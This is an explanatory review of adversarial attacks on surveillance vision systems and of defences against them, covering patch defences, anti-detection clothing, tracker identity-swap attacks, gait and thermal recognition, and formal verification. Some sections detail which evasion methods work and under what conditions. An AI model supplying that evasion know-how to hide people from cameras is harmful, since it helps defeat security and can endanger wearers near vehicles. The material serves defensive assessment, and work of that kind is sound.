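Those accuracy figures, like most in this field, are average precision. To compute it, software ranks all the boxes by confidence and moves down the list, recording how many people it has found and what share of the boxes are correct. Average precision summarises these results in one number, which is 100% when every person has a correct box ranked above all the false ones. Researchers usually count a box as correct if its overlap with the true box, the IoU, is at least 0.5.

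Average precision depends on the order of the scores, not on the threshold the operator has set. Suppose a detector finds 100 people with scores of 0.9, and its false boxes all score 0.2. If an attack lowers every correct score to 0.3, the order stays the same and average precision is still 100%, but at a threshold of 0.5 the system misses all 100 people. An attack that produces many confident false boxes lowers average precision without hiding anyone.

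For surveillance, the more useful measure is recall at the operator's threshold, the share of people the system finds. *Adversarial Background*, by Onoda, Tsuruoka and colleagues, reports this measure for simulated scenes filled with an adversarial texture. The texture reduced the recall of a small YOLO network by 43 percentage points. Recall still fell by 35 points with ObjectSeeker, a defence certified against patches of limited number and size. This doesn't refute the certificate, which doesn't cover a texture across the whole scene.

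### Eleven defences on the same patches

Developers of patch defences have tended to test them on patches they chose and placed themselves. Zheng and colleagues tested 11 defences on the same set of images. They used 13 attack methods and 11 detectors to make 94 patches, then applied these to photographs from two standard collections, producing 94,000 images. Two of the defences have certificates. For the other nine, the table gives the average precision for people across all the detectors and for the worst combination of detector and attack.

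| Defence | How it finds the patch | Mean | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | Generative model | 76.5% | 55.8% |
| PAD | Segmentation | 76.1% | 41.0% |
| NAPGuard | Trained patch detector | 75.9% | 46.9% |
| LGS | Abrupt changes between pixels | 71.6% | 29.6% |
| AD-YOLO | Trained patch detector | 63.1% | 26.6% |
| SAC | Segmentation | 60.9% | 20.6% |
| Jedi | Unusually disordered regions | 58.9% | 19.0% |
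| Zmask | Unusually strong activity inside the network | 56.7% | 6.4% |
| DIFFender | Generative model | 56.2% | 12.0% |

Without any defence, the mean was 30.7%. The top three defences are nearly tied on average, but NutNet is clearly ahead in the worst case and is among the fastest. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, while a camera running at 25 frames a second allows 0.04 seconds per frame.

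The choice of detector mattered at least as much as the choice of defence. Without a defence, average precision under attack ranged from 4.6% for Deformable DETR, which uses a transformer, to 65.1% for YOLOv7. NutNet lowered YOLOv7's figure slightly, to 63.7%. An operator should therefore test a defence on the detector it will protect, because a defence that works well on average may not help that detector.

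Two attacks make patches that resemble natural images, and most defences barely improved detection against them. SAC, for example, changed average precision by less than a quarter of a percentage point. Zheng and colleagues treat this as a failure of the defences and attribute it to the natural patches' different statistics. But these patches were also weak attacks. Undefended detectors still scored 71% to 73% against them, compared with 34% to 44% against three other attacks. Each of the six defences compared had its lowest final accuracy against one of those three. An attacker who wants to evade the detector would therefore still do better with a conspicuous patch, unless a guard is also watching and could notice it.

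How well a defence located patches did not reliably predict how well people were detected. NAPGuard located patches best, but the attack success rate was lowest with NutNet, which was only average at locating them. In the phone test, PAD found the patches but often mistook people for patches and erased them too, so several weaker defences outperformed it.

Retraining SAC, AD-YOLO and NAPGuard on the new collection raised average precision by an average of 15 points. Against one of two clothing patterns that the collection did not include, SAC improved from 4% to 71%, while AD-YOLO improved only from 18% to 22%. Training on varied patches can evidently help a great deal against unfamiliar ones, but not for every defence.

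### When the attack targets the defence

The patches in the main comparison target detectors without defenses, so none of these results comes from an adaptive attack. When Zheng and colleagues adapted their attacks to the defenses, the defenses' ranking changed. PAD stayed relatively robust, while SAC was easy to bypass. DIFFender, which ranked last in the table, resisted better than NutNet, which ranked first.

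Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's resistance to its large segmentation model, which makes useful gradients hard to obtain. That is a weak reason for confidence, because an attacker who knows the defence can often work around this obstacle.

Li and colleagues also attacked several of the same defences adaptively, which allows a rough comparison. All figures below are average precision for Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them. The first column comes from Zheng and colleagues, and the others from Li and colleagues, who used Thys's type of patch and then AdvTexture, a pattern that covers the whole outfit.

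| Defence | Patches made for the bare detector | Adaptive patch | Adaptive clothing texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 37.3% | 0.2% |
| NAPGuard | 85.8% | 47.0% | 2.2% |
| LGS | 80.6% | 24.1% | 3.9% |
| AD-YOLO | 72.8% | 39.0% | 0.5% |
| Jedi | 68.1% | 64.4% | 2.3% |
| SAC | 65.8% | 57.1% | 0.3% |

The first column averages many attacks on two image collections, so only the order of the defences can be compared between studies, and that order is almost reversed. The two defences that did worst against ready-made patches did best against an adaptive patch, while LGS did worse against it than no defence. An assessor who relied on the first column would therefore have chosen the wrong defence.

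Jedi's result partly supports Zheng and colleagues' argument that some defences resist adaptive attacks because they target properties a patch needs to work. The argument holds for the patch but not for the clothing, against which every defence in the table was nearly useless. The clothing covers most of the body, so a defence that removes it from the image would also remove much of the person.

### Training on patches and faint noise together

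PBCAT, Li and colleagues' own method, changes the detector itself instead of cleaning its input. It is a form of adversarial training, which repeatedly looks for a damaging change to each training image and then adjusts the network to give the right answer anyway:

minimise over the network's weights: E[ max L(f(x + δ), y) ].

Here L measures the detector's error and y contains the true boxes. The change δ has two parts. For about half of the objects, the software picks a square at a random place inside the box and divides it into 64 small tiles. It then alters the 32 tiles where the gradient is largest, by up to 64 of the 255 brightness levels. It also adds noise of up to 4 levels to the entire image.

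The noise is there because clothing covers much more of a person than a small patch does. Li and colleagues found that enlarging the training patches too far made the detector worse, perhaps because such patches destroy most of the information about the object.

In the next table, AdvOD is an earlier method that trains on faint noise alone, and AdvCaT is a second clothing texture, made to resemble camouflage. The clothing results come from tests on a computer-generated person placed in photographs.

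| Detector | Clean photographs | Patch | Clean generated scenes | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 37.3% | 86.4% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| AdvOD | 95.9% | 56.1% | 92.5% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 92.5% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

This is a large gain against attacks that had full access to the trained network. Accuracy on clean photographs fell by 0.8 percentage points. On the generated scenes, clean accuracy rose by about 6 points, but it rose just as much with AdvOD, so training with patches is probably not the reason. Training took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 for AdvOD.

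Both parts of the change were necessary. Training on square patches alone left average precision at 35.4% against the patch attack and below 2% against both kinds of clothing. Adding the noise raised it to 72.8% against the patch attack and to 24.9% and 19.5% against the two kinds of clothing. Choosing the tiles by gradient produced the rest of the improvement.

PBCAT worked less evenly on other detectors. On FCOS, which finds objects in a single pass, it scored 58.0% against the patch, only 4.1 points more than ordinary training (53.9%). Li and colleagues report a larger advantage of 28.1 points over AdvOD, because AdvOD had made that detector much worse. On a transformer-based detector, PBCAT reached 56.8% against AdvCaT but only 16.8% against AdvTexture.

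Li and colleagues did not try PBCAT on any YOLO detector, because the method starts from an adversarially trained network and none was available for YOLO. An operator whose cameras run YOLO therefore has no direct evidence that PBCAT would work for them.

The physical evidence is also limited. The trained detector found people wearing adversarial clothing in most frames of four videos, but Li and colleagues give no counts. They argue that digital tests are sufficient because printing errors and changes of light only weaken an attack. This is reasonable for a given pattern, but real scenes also contain people who are distant, crouching or half hidden, and they are harder to detect even without an attack. An average precision of 60% in clean, generated scenes may overstate how well the detector would work in a car park at night.

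### A test in a mock shop

Na and colleagues ran something closer to a site test, although their system detected snacks and fruit rather than people. They built a shelf like those in unstaffed shops, pointed a webcam at it and put printed patches on or near the goods. They tested three attacks: hiding a product, creating one that was not there, and altering one so that the system mistook it for another. Each physical test ran for 150 consecutive frames. The table shows success rates against YOLOv5, using the better of two digital patches.

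| Failure | Snacks, digital | Snacks, webcam | Fruit, digital | Fruit, webcam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding | 91% | 69% | 95% | 78% |
| Creating | 35% | 24% | 48% | 45% |
| Altering | 18% | 10% | 23% | 10% |

The digital and webcam tests used different selections of products, so the gap between their results is approximate. It still suggests that a purely digital test would overstate how often the printed patch hides something, but that the printed patch remains a threat.

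For a person detector, changing a person's label has the same effect as hiding the person, because a camera system that labels a man as a dog will not pass him to the tracker. A test of person detection should therefore count both as misses. It should separately count detections of people who are not there, since these waste an operator's time but do not conceal anyone.

The most valuable part of the design is its control, a patch of random noise. In front of the webcam, the detector missed the product behind the noise in only four of 150 frames for a snack and two for a fruit, so the effect of the computed patch came from its pattern. In the digital test on Faster R-CNN, however, noise alone hid 66% of the snacks and the computed patches hid 74% to 82%, so most of that apparent success came from covering the product. Without a control, an assessor would have attributed the full 82% to the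 adversarial pattern.

Na and colleagues tested no defence, but their attacks were less effective when the attacker knew less about the detector. Patches made on Faster R-CNN hid only about 50% of snacks from YOLOv5, compared with 34% for noise. This rose to as much as 72% when the attacker could query the target and train a substitute on its outputs. Operators can therefore get some protection by not exposing the detector's outputs. Na and colleagues also noticed that boxes created away from a real product were about the size of the patch, so a check for implausibly small boxes might catch some of them.

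The percentages should not be applied to people, because people bend, turn and wear clothes that fold, while a packet of crisps always looks much the same. But a surveillance operator could copy the procedure almost unchanged, using the site's own cameras, a noise control and a count of every frame.

### Clothing sold as protection from cameras

Several companies now sell clothing that is supposed to confuse surveillance software, often with absolute claims. *Simon Weckert creates Digital Camouflage shirt to avoid AI video surveillance* (Ravenscroft, 2026) describes a shirt that "cannot be detected using AI video systems". Adversarial Apparel's *Anti-Surveillance T-Shirts* advertises patterns that disrupt face recognition, "body mapping" and object detection, but gives no figures.

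Measured effects are more modest. An adversarial T-shirt hid its wearer from person detectors 52% to 63% of the time in physical tests, according to Biometric Update's *Researchers look for biometric systems’ blind spots*. *This Real-Life "Invisibility Cloak" Hides You From Person-Detecting Machine Learning Models* reports that sweatshirts designed against YOLOv2 worked about half the time. Even at 63%, someone who spends ten seconds in front of a camera running at 25 frames a second would be detected in about 90 frames.

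Newer research garments do better. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems*, report success above 80% in varied surroundings, against both ordinary and infrared cameras. Zhou (2025), in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, describes printed garments that reliably suppressed detection in indoor and outdoor recordings. These are laboratory prototypes, however, and their results don't show whether a different pattern on a shirt from an online shop would work.

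The best-documented product is noRecognition, by the security specialist Bill Swearingen. He ran 31.7 million digital tests and promises patterns that scramble 11 computer vision models, according to Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026). Swearingen says he has beaten every model he has tried, but that a pattern that beats one often fails against others. The number of tests is weak evidence that the patterns work more widely, because a search that tries millions of patterns on the same few models will find some that suit those models. A stronger test would use a model that played no part in the search.

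Digital tests also don't show what happens to printed fabric. Startland News' *No Recognition* (2026) reported that testing the fabric against physical cameras was still a goal in June. In the first public trial, in August, a patterned car drove past a roadside camera. According to TechSpot, Swearingen told reporters "We proved it was effective", but a test of one car doesn't show whether a patterned shirt would work.

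Much of the advertising also confuses person detection with face recognition. A printed sweater does not change the wearer's face, so software that looks for faces directly may be unaffected. When the Italian label Cap_able claimed in 2023 that its clothes made people invisible to facial recognition, the face recognition company NtechLab replied that its system worked anyway, according to Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion*. Both companies have products to sell, so neither claim can replace an independent test.

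Even a garment that works today may not work for long. In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, Schneier (2026) worries that such clothing is mostly "security theater", since a new version of the software could defeat a pattern that had passed serious testing. In The New York Sun's *The Ugly Sweaters That Make You Invisible to Face Recognition Technology*, one of Cap_able's designers agrees that the garments cannot protect people forever. Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns off the internet so that camera operators cannot train on them. However, SAC improved detection against a pattern missing from its training, which suggests that keeping patterns secret may not be enough.

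Assessors can buy these clothes cheaply and should include them in a test, with an ordinary patterned shirt as the control. If a garment hides its wearer from the detector, anyone who buys one can exploit the weakness. If none does, the test shows only that the detector withstands these patterns, which were made for other detectors.

### Privacy and security

The case for the clothing is that people in public places have few other ways to refuse automated tracking. Swearingen told Startland News that private camera companies can sell data without a warrant, and he wants people to appear on video without software identifying or following them. *Can fashion beat facial recognition?* (Yaacov, 2026) cites a British poll in which about 60% of respondents saw facial recognition as another step towards a surveillance society. The clothes can also serve as a visible protest, whether or not they work.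 In *Anti-surveillance clothing is getting cheaper, but don’t expect an invisibility cloak*, Vargas (2026) thinks they are currently better as a privacy statement than as protection.

The argument against such shirts is that they could hide burglars as well as protesters. Li and colleagues acknowledge that robust detectors could make surveillance more intrusive, but judge that the benefits to public safety and autonomous driving generally outweigh this. Cars also use person detectors to avoid pedestrians, so a pattern that worked on every detector, which Swearingen is looking for, could endanger its wearer by making them harder for a car to detect.

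For now, the more likely harm is that people will rely on clothing that does not work, a risk Schneier describes. Someone who attends a demonstration only because they trust an untested shirt is worse off than someone who knows the cameras can see them.

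## Testing tracking, combined sensors and video recognition

A surveillance system may track someone without interruption even if their shirt hides them in half of all frames, because most systems combine evidence from many frames before they act. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026) therefore reviews attacks by whether they persist over time, which sensors they involve, what physically carries them, and what errors they cause in the whole system. Many attacks that look impressive on single images do poorly on the first two criteria.

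### How a tracker keeps an identity

Most trackers use "tracking by detection". The software predicts where each tracked person's box will be in the next frame, usually by assuming steady movement. It then matches these predictions to the boxes the detector finds, choosing the pairing with the greatest total overlap. Each matched box takes the identity of its track. If a track has no match, the software keeps predicting for a while in case the person reappears.

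Suppose a tracker tolerates five missed frames in a row. If the detector misses two frames in every five, it misses 40% of frames, but no gap is longer than two frames, so the person keeps one identity throughout. If it misses only six frames out of 100, but all in a row, the track ends and the person comes back under a new identity.

Real trackers can wait much longer before deleting a track. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, cite recommended settings for 30 frames a second, under which a tracker deletes a track after 60 missed frames and starts a new one after six detections in a row. They conclude that an attack that only hides an object must succeed in at least 98% of frames to affect the tracker.

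That figure applies to someone the system is already following. A person who walks into view wearing an adversarial shirt has no track yet, and only has to prevent six detections in a row. If frames are independent and each continues a run with probability p, the earlier formula for phone lockouts extends to a run of any length n. The expected number of frames is

(1 − pⁿ) / ((1 − p)pⁿ).

With the recommended settings, this gives:

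| Frames in which the detector misses the person | Average time until a track starts | Average time until an existing track ends |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 14 seconds | Never in practice |
| 80% | 11 minutes | 30 hours |
| 90% | 10 hours | 3 minutes |
| 98% | Never in practice | 4 seconds |

An 80% success rate is therefore nearly useless for escaping an existing track, but it could prevent a new one from starting for as long as most people stay in view. In practice, missed detections cluster because a printed pattern works at some angles and not at others. A track might start when the wearer is side-on to the camera for one second and end when they face it for three. An assessor should film complete walks, starting before the person enters the frame.

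### Identity switches and how to score them

An identity switch occurs when the software gives a person a different identity from the one they had before. The most common tracking score, MOTA, counts switches along with missed people and false boxes:

MOTA = 1 − (misses + false boxes + identity switches) / number of true boxes.

MOTA penalizes an identity switch the same as one missed frame, however long the wrong identity lasts. *FaceQSORT* (2025) points out that a tracker that follows someone correctly 90% of the time can get the same MOTA as one that does so 60% of the time.

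IDF1 measures identity more directly. It pairs each real person with at most one track, counts the boxes that agree with that pairing, and divides by the average of the number of true boxes and the number of predicted boxes. The table applies both scores to three cases, each lasting 100 frames:

| Case | People detected | MOTA | IDF1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector misses two frames in five, identity kept | 60% | 60% | 75% |
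| Detector misses six frames in a row halfway through, new identity afterwards | 94% | 93% | 48% |
| Two people swap identities halfway through | 100% | 99% | 50% |

The first case scores worst on detection rate and MOTA, but it is the only one in which the system still assigns people the correct identities.

*HOTA* (2020) describes a flaw in IDF1, which can fall when detection improves. In the second case, if the detector never found the person again after the gap, IDF1 would rise from 48% to 64%, because there would be no boxes under the new identity to count against the tracker. The HOTA score avoids this by considering every overlapping pair of real path and track. An assessor should report either score with the number of switches and the longest time a person spent under the wrong identity.

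### Attacks on trackers

Jia and colleagues' attack replaced an object's true bounding box with a false one slightly to the side, so the tracker attached the object's identity to the false box and estimated the wrong direction of travel. On 20 driving videos, this took two or three frames on average. With three frames, the attack succeeded nearly every time, while attacks that only hid the object succeeded at most 25% of the time. The damage lasted longer because the tracker could keep following the wrong path for up to two seconds. The attack was digital and white-box, so a printed object would probably succeed less often.

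In *PapMOT*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025) designed printable patches that create false boxes and confuse the matching. They put patches on half of the boxes in several standard video collections. Their headline success rate, 94.6% for the tracker ByteTrack on the MOT17 collection, is the average fall in the MOTA and IDF1 scores (about 47 points) divided by the share of boxes attacked.

An ordinary person-hiding patch lowered the scores by about 31 points but caused only 7% of the maximum number of identity switches the researchers considered possible, compared with 80% for PapMOT. A patch can evidently do a lot of damage to detection and leave identities mostly intact. Long and colleagues had also used MOT17 to make their patches, which probably makes the attack look more effective than it would otherwise. On the more crowded MOT20, the scores fell by about 29 points.

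The physical tests were demonstrations. As a control, plain white, plain black and photographic patches of the same size were tested, and they did not change the identity assigned to the wearer. The adversarial patches worked only between about 0.8 and 4.1 metres from the camera, which is closer than most street cameras are to passers-by, and generally within 15 degrees of straight on.

### Confusing a tracker by walking

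*Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (Wang, Man and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack in which the attacker moves near another person in a way that the tracker predicts badly, so that the two exchange identities or one takes the other's. The attack uses no patch, every image is genuine and the detector works correctly, so a defence that looks for patches or noise will not detect it.

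The weakness is in how the tracker matches people to tracks. It chooses the pairing with the lowest total mismatch score. Suppose the correct pairing of two people with their tracks scores 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3, and the swapped pairing scores 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. The tracker then swaps their identities. Some trackers also compare appearance, using an embedding of each person. If that adds 0.1 for each correct pair and 0.5 for each wrong one, the totals become 1.5 and 2.1, and the tracker keeps the identities right. If the two people dress alike and each wrong pair adds only 0.15, the totals are 1.5 and 1.4, and the tracker swaps them again.

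Wang and colleagues tested six trackers with a fixed camera looking down on pedestrians. The figures in brackets show how often the trackers got identities wrong when people simply crossed paths.

| Tracker | Uses appearance | Simulated attacker | Real person, similar clothes | Real person, different clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | No | 100% (0%) | 30% (8%) | 32.5% (6%) |
| ByteTrack | No | 89% (0%) | 40% (12%) | 30% (8%) |
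| OC-SORT | No | 92% (0%) | 27.5% (6%) | 32.5% (6%) |
| Deep OC-SORT | Yes | 93% (0%) | 45% (14%) | 22.5% (10%) |
| BoT-SORT | Yes | 74% (0%) | 6.5% (4%) | 5% (2%) |
| StrongSORT | Yes | 84% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |

The simulated attacker looked identical to the target, could calculate and follow an exact path, and faced a tracker with perfect bounding boxes. The real attackers relied on instinct, so their results better indicate what a pedestrian could do today. They still caused errors several times as often as ordinary walking did on four of the six trackers.

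The 0% attack success rates against StrongSORT are encouraging but not conclusive. Each rate comes from roughly 40 attempts, so the true rate could be as high as 7%. The simulated paths that fooled StrongSORT 84% of the time were calculated for SORT, so an attack designed for StrongSORT might succeed more often.

Wang and colleagues suggest adding depth information from several cameras or using a better model of movement. They warn that tuning a tracker to expect strange movements could cause more identity switches among people who walk normally, so tests of this change should include ordinary crowds.

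### Re-identification across cameras

Between cameras, the system has no predicted position and must rely on whole-body embeddings. Recent work concentrates on attacks that transfer. *Prompt-driven Transferable Adversarial Attack on Person Re-Identification with Attribute-aware Textual Inversion* (2025) reports a 22.9% improvement over earlier attacks when both the network and the image collection differ from those used to make the attack. This figure compares how far attacks lower a network's accuracy and does not give the chance that a particular person would escape recognition. *Modality Unified Attack for Omni-Modality Person Re-Identification* (2025) uses a single attack against several kinds of sensor.

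Defences are scarcer, according to *Debiased Dual-Invariant Defense for Adversarially Robust Person Re-Identification* (2025). One reason is that the system must recognise people who were not in its training data, so robustness learned on the people in that data may not extend to them.

Re-identification software returns a ranked list of candidates. An attack that moves the right person from first place to fifth counts as a success if the test scores only first place, but it achieves little if an operator looks at the top ten. The test should therefore use the length of list that operators actually read.

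The test should also show the altered clothing to both cameras. If a tester changes only one image of each pair, the result applies only to someone who changes clothes between cameras. Someone who wears the same strange shirt past both cameras may be easier to match, because the shirt is distinctive.

### Recognising people by their walk

Gait recognition has the attraction that it works at a distance and on low-resolution video. Bukhari, Yasmin and colleagues, in *Secure Gait Recognition-Based Smart Surveillance Systems Against Universal Adversarial Attacks*, tested a convolutional network that identifies people from a gait energy image. To make one, the software cuts the walker's silhouette Iₜ out of each of T frames and averages the results:

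G(x, y) = (1/T) · Σ Iₜ(x, y).

The network identified the right person out of 124 in 97.6% of tests. Bukhari and colleagues then computed a universal perturbation, a single pattern added to everyone's image. At the larger per-pixel limits they tried, it caused errors 72% to 74% of the time, compared with about 8% for random noise of the same size. Lowering the limit from 0.08 to 0.06 cut the error rate from 74% to 30%.

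A universal pattern saves the attacker from computing a new one for each walk, but they still have to insert it into the averaged image, which exists only inside the software. Doing this through the camera would be much harder. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a walk lasts 50 frames, corrupting one silhouette changes any pixel of the average by at most 0.02, so a change of 0.08 needs the same error in at least four frames. Averaging therefore protects against brief disturbances, but not against a long coat, which alters every silhouette. The tests left out the walks with coats and bags in the same collection.

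Bukhari and colleagues defended the network by continuing its training on a mixture of clean images and images altered with ten universal patterns. They then computed new patterns against the retrained network, which is the right way to test it. The error rate was about 2%, roughly the same as with no attack. This is strong evidence that the defence works against universal patterns of this kind and size. A pattern computed for one particular walk is a harder test, because it does not have to work for everyone else.

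### Recognising actions

Video classifiers label what is happening in a clip, such as archery or a haircut. *Correction-based Defense Against Adversarial Video Attacks via Discretization-Enhanced Video Compressive Sensing* (Song, Cong and colleagues, 2024) proposes SECVID, a defence that cleans each clip before it reaches an unchanged classifier. A convolutional network first turns every frame into a representation in which most values are close to zero. SECVID then replaces the values with the nearest of 1,024 typical ones, which removes many small changes, and a second network rebuilds the frame.

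They tested it on two collections of action videos, UCF-101 and HMDB-51, with two classifiers and 3,911 attacked videos. They used five attacks. StyleFool changes a video's colours and textures, and Geo-Trap estimates a damaging pattern through repeated queries; each had a targeted and an untargeted version. The fifth attack, U3D, adds one smooth noise pattern to many videos. The table gives ranges over all attacks, classifiers and collections, except for clean accuracy, which is for the I3D classifier on UCF-101.

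| Defence | Attacked videos handled correctly | Clean accuracy | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 87.6% | 1× |
| AdvIT, a check for consistency between frames | 9–31% | Flags 3.2% of clean videos | 41–70× |
| Adversarial training | 38–65% | 87.3% | 1× |
| DiffPure, a generative cleaner | 54–71% | 82.9% | 43–74× |
| SECVID | 79–100% | 85.2% | 1.7–4.4× |

Song and colleagues report improvements of 38.5% to 866.2%, but these are relative to the other defences' scores. Compared with DiffPure on UCF-101 with the other classifier, C3D, the average gain is about 22 percentage points. This is still large, and the loss of accuracy is modest, at 2 to 5 points. Training takes 7.5 hours for one collection and 15 for the other, apparently excluding the eight hours needed to choose the 1,024 values.

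Some of the results look too good. SECVID recovered all 76 UCF-101 videos that untargeted Geo-Trap had altered to fool C3D, even though it lowers C3D's accuracy on clean videos from 78.3% to 73.7%. It must therefore make C3D misclassify at least 6% of the clean videos it had classified correctly. The attacked videos were probably easier to classify than average. Two tables also give different success rates, 83% and 100%, for the same combination of attack, classifier and dataset.

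A more serious problem is that the five attacks were designed for classifiers without SECVID. Song and colleagues ran what they call an adaptive test, in which SECVID handled 72% to 89% of videos correctly, but the attack was a square of random noise covering 5% of each frame. The 79% to 100% range is therefore an upper limit until someone tests SECVID with an attack optimised through the cleaning step.

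AdvIT's poor result is the most useful one for judging whether comparing frames over time adds protection. AdvIT predicts each frame from the preceding frames and flags a video when the prediction is poor. This catches noise that flickers, but U3D and StyleFool change neighbouring frames in similar ways, so the altered video stays consistent. A shirt printed with an adversarial pattern also looks consistent from frame to frame because the pattern is physically present in the scene.

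An operator also cannot assume that an attack will fail because the attacker doesn't know where the software cuts a live stream into clips. Li (2021), in *Spatial and Motion Context for Adversarial Attacks on Vision Systems*, designed perturbations that still work when they are not aligned in time with the clips.

### Detecting unusual events

Video anomaly detectors flag accidents, fights and other abnormal events. *FrameShield* (2025) trains one to resist attack and measures its performance by AUC, the chance that an abnormal frame scores higher than a normal one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

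| Collection | All test videos, clean | All test videos, attacked | Anomalous sections only, clean | Anomalous sections only, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAD | 85.1% | 77.2% | 50.9% | 30.0% |
| UCF-Crime | 80.2% | 78.7% | 60.1% | 53.4% |
| MSAD | 78.9% | 76.2% | 64.4% | 60.2% |

Attacks barely lower the results for all videos, but the results for the anomalous sections are poor even without an attack. The detector seems better at telling which videos are unusual than at finding the moment when something happens, and live alerts require the second ability.

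The attack was thorough, with 1,000 steps, but it could change each pixel by at most half a grey level, which rounding to whole levels would erase. The test shows that the detector resists very faint interference, but not how it would respond to a visible object.

### Visible and thermal cameras together

Thermal cameras detect heat, so a printed pattern alone should have little effect on them. Some researchers have therefore made clothing that affects both thermal and visible-light cameras. Long and colleagues' heated T-shirt looks plain black until the wearer switches it on, so a guard checking people at the entrance would see nothing unusual. It takes 50 seconds to work fully.

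In digital tests, the pattern hid 38% to 54% of the people that four detectors had found in one visible-light dataset, and 80% to 89% in one thermal dataset. In physical demonstrations, it worked up to 30 metres away and within 35 degrees of straight on. Beyond 30 metres, the visible-light camera detected the wearer again. The reported physical success rate of over 80% is surprisingly high compared with the digital results for visible light, perhaps partly because the team made shirts only from its ten best patterns.

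How much a second camera helps depends on how the system combines the two. In the digital tests, the detector YOLOv5 missed 49.9% of people in visible light and 88.6% in thermal images. If these misses are independent, a system that accepts a detection from either camera misses the wearer 44% of the time, only six points less than with the visible-light camera alone. If the system instead requires both cameras to agree, perhaps to reduce false alarms, it misses the wearer 94% of the time, more often than with either camera alone.

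The same thermal camera is very valuable against a shirt that works only in visible light. If it missed 5% of people, a rule that accepts a detection from either camera would miss only 2.5%.

Dela Cruz and colleagues suggest treating disagreement between the cameras as a warning. Under the same assumptions, the cameras would disagree about the person in the heated shirt in half of all frames, so this could work even against an attack on both cameras. At night, however, a visible-light camera may miss everyone, which would set off the warning constantly. An assessor should measure how often the cameras disagree about ordinary people at the same site and hour.

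Thermal tests also need a control, because any clothing that holds in heat changes the thermal image. *Infrared Invisible Clothing* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2022) reports that a computed pattern lowered a detector's average precision by 64.6%, compared with 28.3% for a random pattern and 22.8% for fully insulated clothing. For a heated shirt, the natural control is an equally warm shirt without the pattern.

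### Checking the scene

A system can also check whether an object belongs in its surroundings. Li trained one to recognise which objects normally appear together and flag violations. Its attack detection rate was more than 20% better than that of methods that ignore context. This approach should work well when an attack changes one label and leaves the rest of the scene unchanged, such as when a detector reports a boat on a pavement.

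Checking context is less promising against someone who wants to go undetected. If the detector returns no box for a person, the check may have nothing to examine, and an empty pavement is normal. Context also cannot show that the tracker has swapped two pedestrians' identities, because the scene still contains two pedestrians. To detect a swap, the system needs evidence that the attacker cannot alter by moving differently, such as a face or a clear difference in clothing.

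Few tests so far combine these conditions. Dela Cruz and colleagues divide testing into five stages (digital tests, physical tests in a laboratory, changes of distance and camera, tracking over time, and several sensors) and find that few studies cover all five. Separate studies cannot show how often an attack defeats several checks at once. If an attack succeeds 50% of the time against a tracker and 50% of the time against a thermal camera, it could defeat both together anywhere from 0% to 50% of the time. An assessor has to send the same person, in the same clothes, through the whole system and count how often all the checks fail at once.

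## Proving that small input changes cannot alter a decision

An attack can fail because no input within the perturbation budget changes the decision, or because the attack missed one that does. Formal verification removes this doubt for a stated budget because the proof covers every input within it, including those nobody tried.

### How an attack can miss

A network small enough to check by hand shows how an attack can miss. It takes three values and applies a convolution with the filter 1, −1:

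h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = x₂ − x₃.

It then sets negative results to zero, a step known as ReLU (rectified linear unit), and adds what is left:

score = ReLU(h₁) + ReLU(h₂).

Suppose an impostor's sample is (0.3, 0.4, 0.5), the threshold is 0.05, and the attacker may change each value by up to 0.1. Both h₁ and h₂ are −0.1, so the score is 0. It stays at 0 under any very small change, so the gradient is zero and a gradient attack starting from this sample has no direction to follow. But (0.4, 0.3, 0.5) is within the attacker's limit and scores 0.1, so the impostor could get in.

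Starting the search from a few random points would solve the problem here, but damaging inputs can be much harder to find in larger networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between verifiers, programs that carry out formal verification. In one set of 60 problems, the designers hid counterexamples (inputs that break the stated property) where projected gradient descent was unlikely to find them. The best entry found 45, while SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that searches with projected gradient descent, found none.

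### One network, three methods

For an impostor's sample of (0.8, 0.3, 0.4), again with ε = 0.1, h₁ is 0.5 and h₂ is −0.1, so the score is 0.5. The operator wants to know whether the score stays below a threshold of 0.78 under every allowed change, and whether it would also stay below 0.72.

The simplest method tracks only the range of each value. Here x₁ can vary from 0.7 to 0.9, x₂ from 0.2 to 0.4 and x₃ from 0.3 to 0.5. h₁ therefore lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and h₂ between −0.3 and 0.1, so the score is at most 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.80. This interval bound is too high because it uses two values of x₂ at once. x₂ must be 0.2 for h₁ to reach 0.7, but 0.4 for h₂ to reach 0.1.

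Linear bounds avoid some of this waste by keeping track of the inputs that h₁ and h₂ share. Since h₁ is always positive, ReLU(h₁) is simply h₁. The sign of h₂ is uncertain, but between −0.3 and 0.1 the graph of ReLU never rises above the straight line joining its two ends:

ReLU(h₂) ≤ 0.25·h₂ + 0.075.

Writing everything in terms of the inputs gives

score ≤ x₁ − 0.75x₂ − 0.25x₃ + 0.075.

The right-hand side is largest when x₁ is as high as possible and the other two are as low as possible, which gives 0.9 − 0.15 − 0.075 + 0.075 = 0.75.

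The third method splits the problem by the sign of h₂. If h₂ is negative or zero, the score is x₁ − x₂, which is at most 0.7. If h₂ is positive, the score is (x₁ − x₂) + (x₂ − x₃) = x₁ − x₃, which is at most 0.6. The maximum is therefore 0.7, and the input (0.9, 0.2, 0.4) reaches it.

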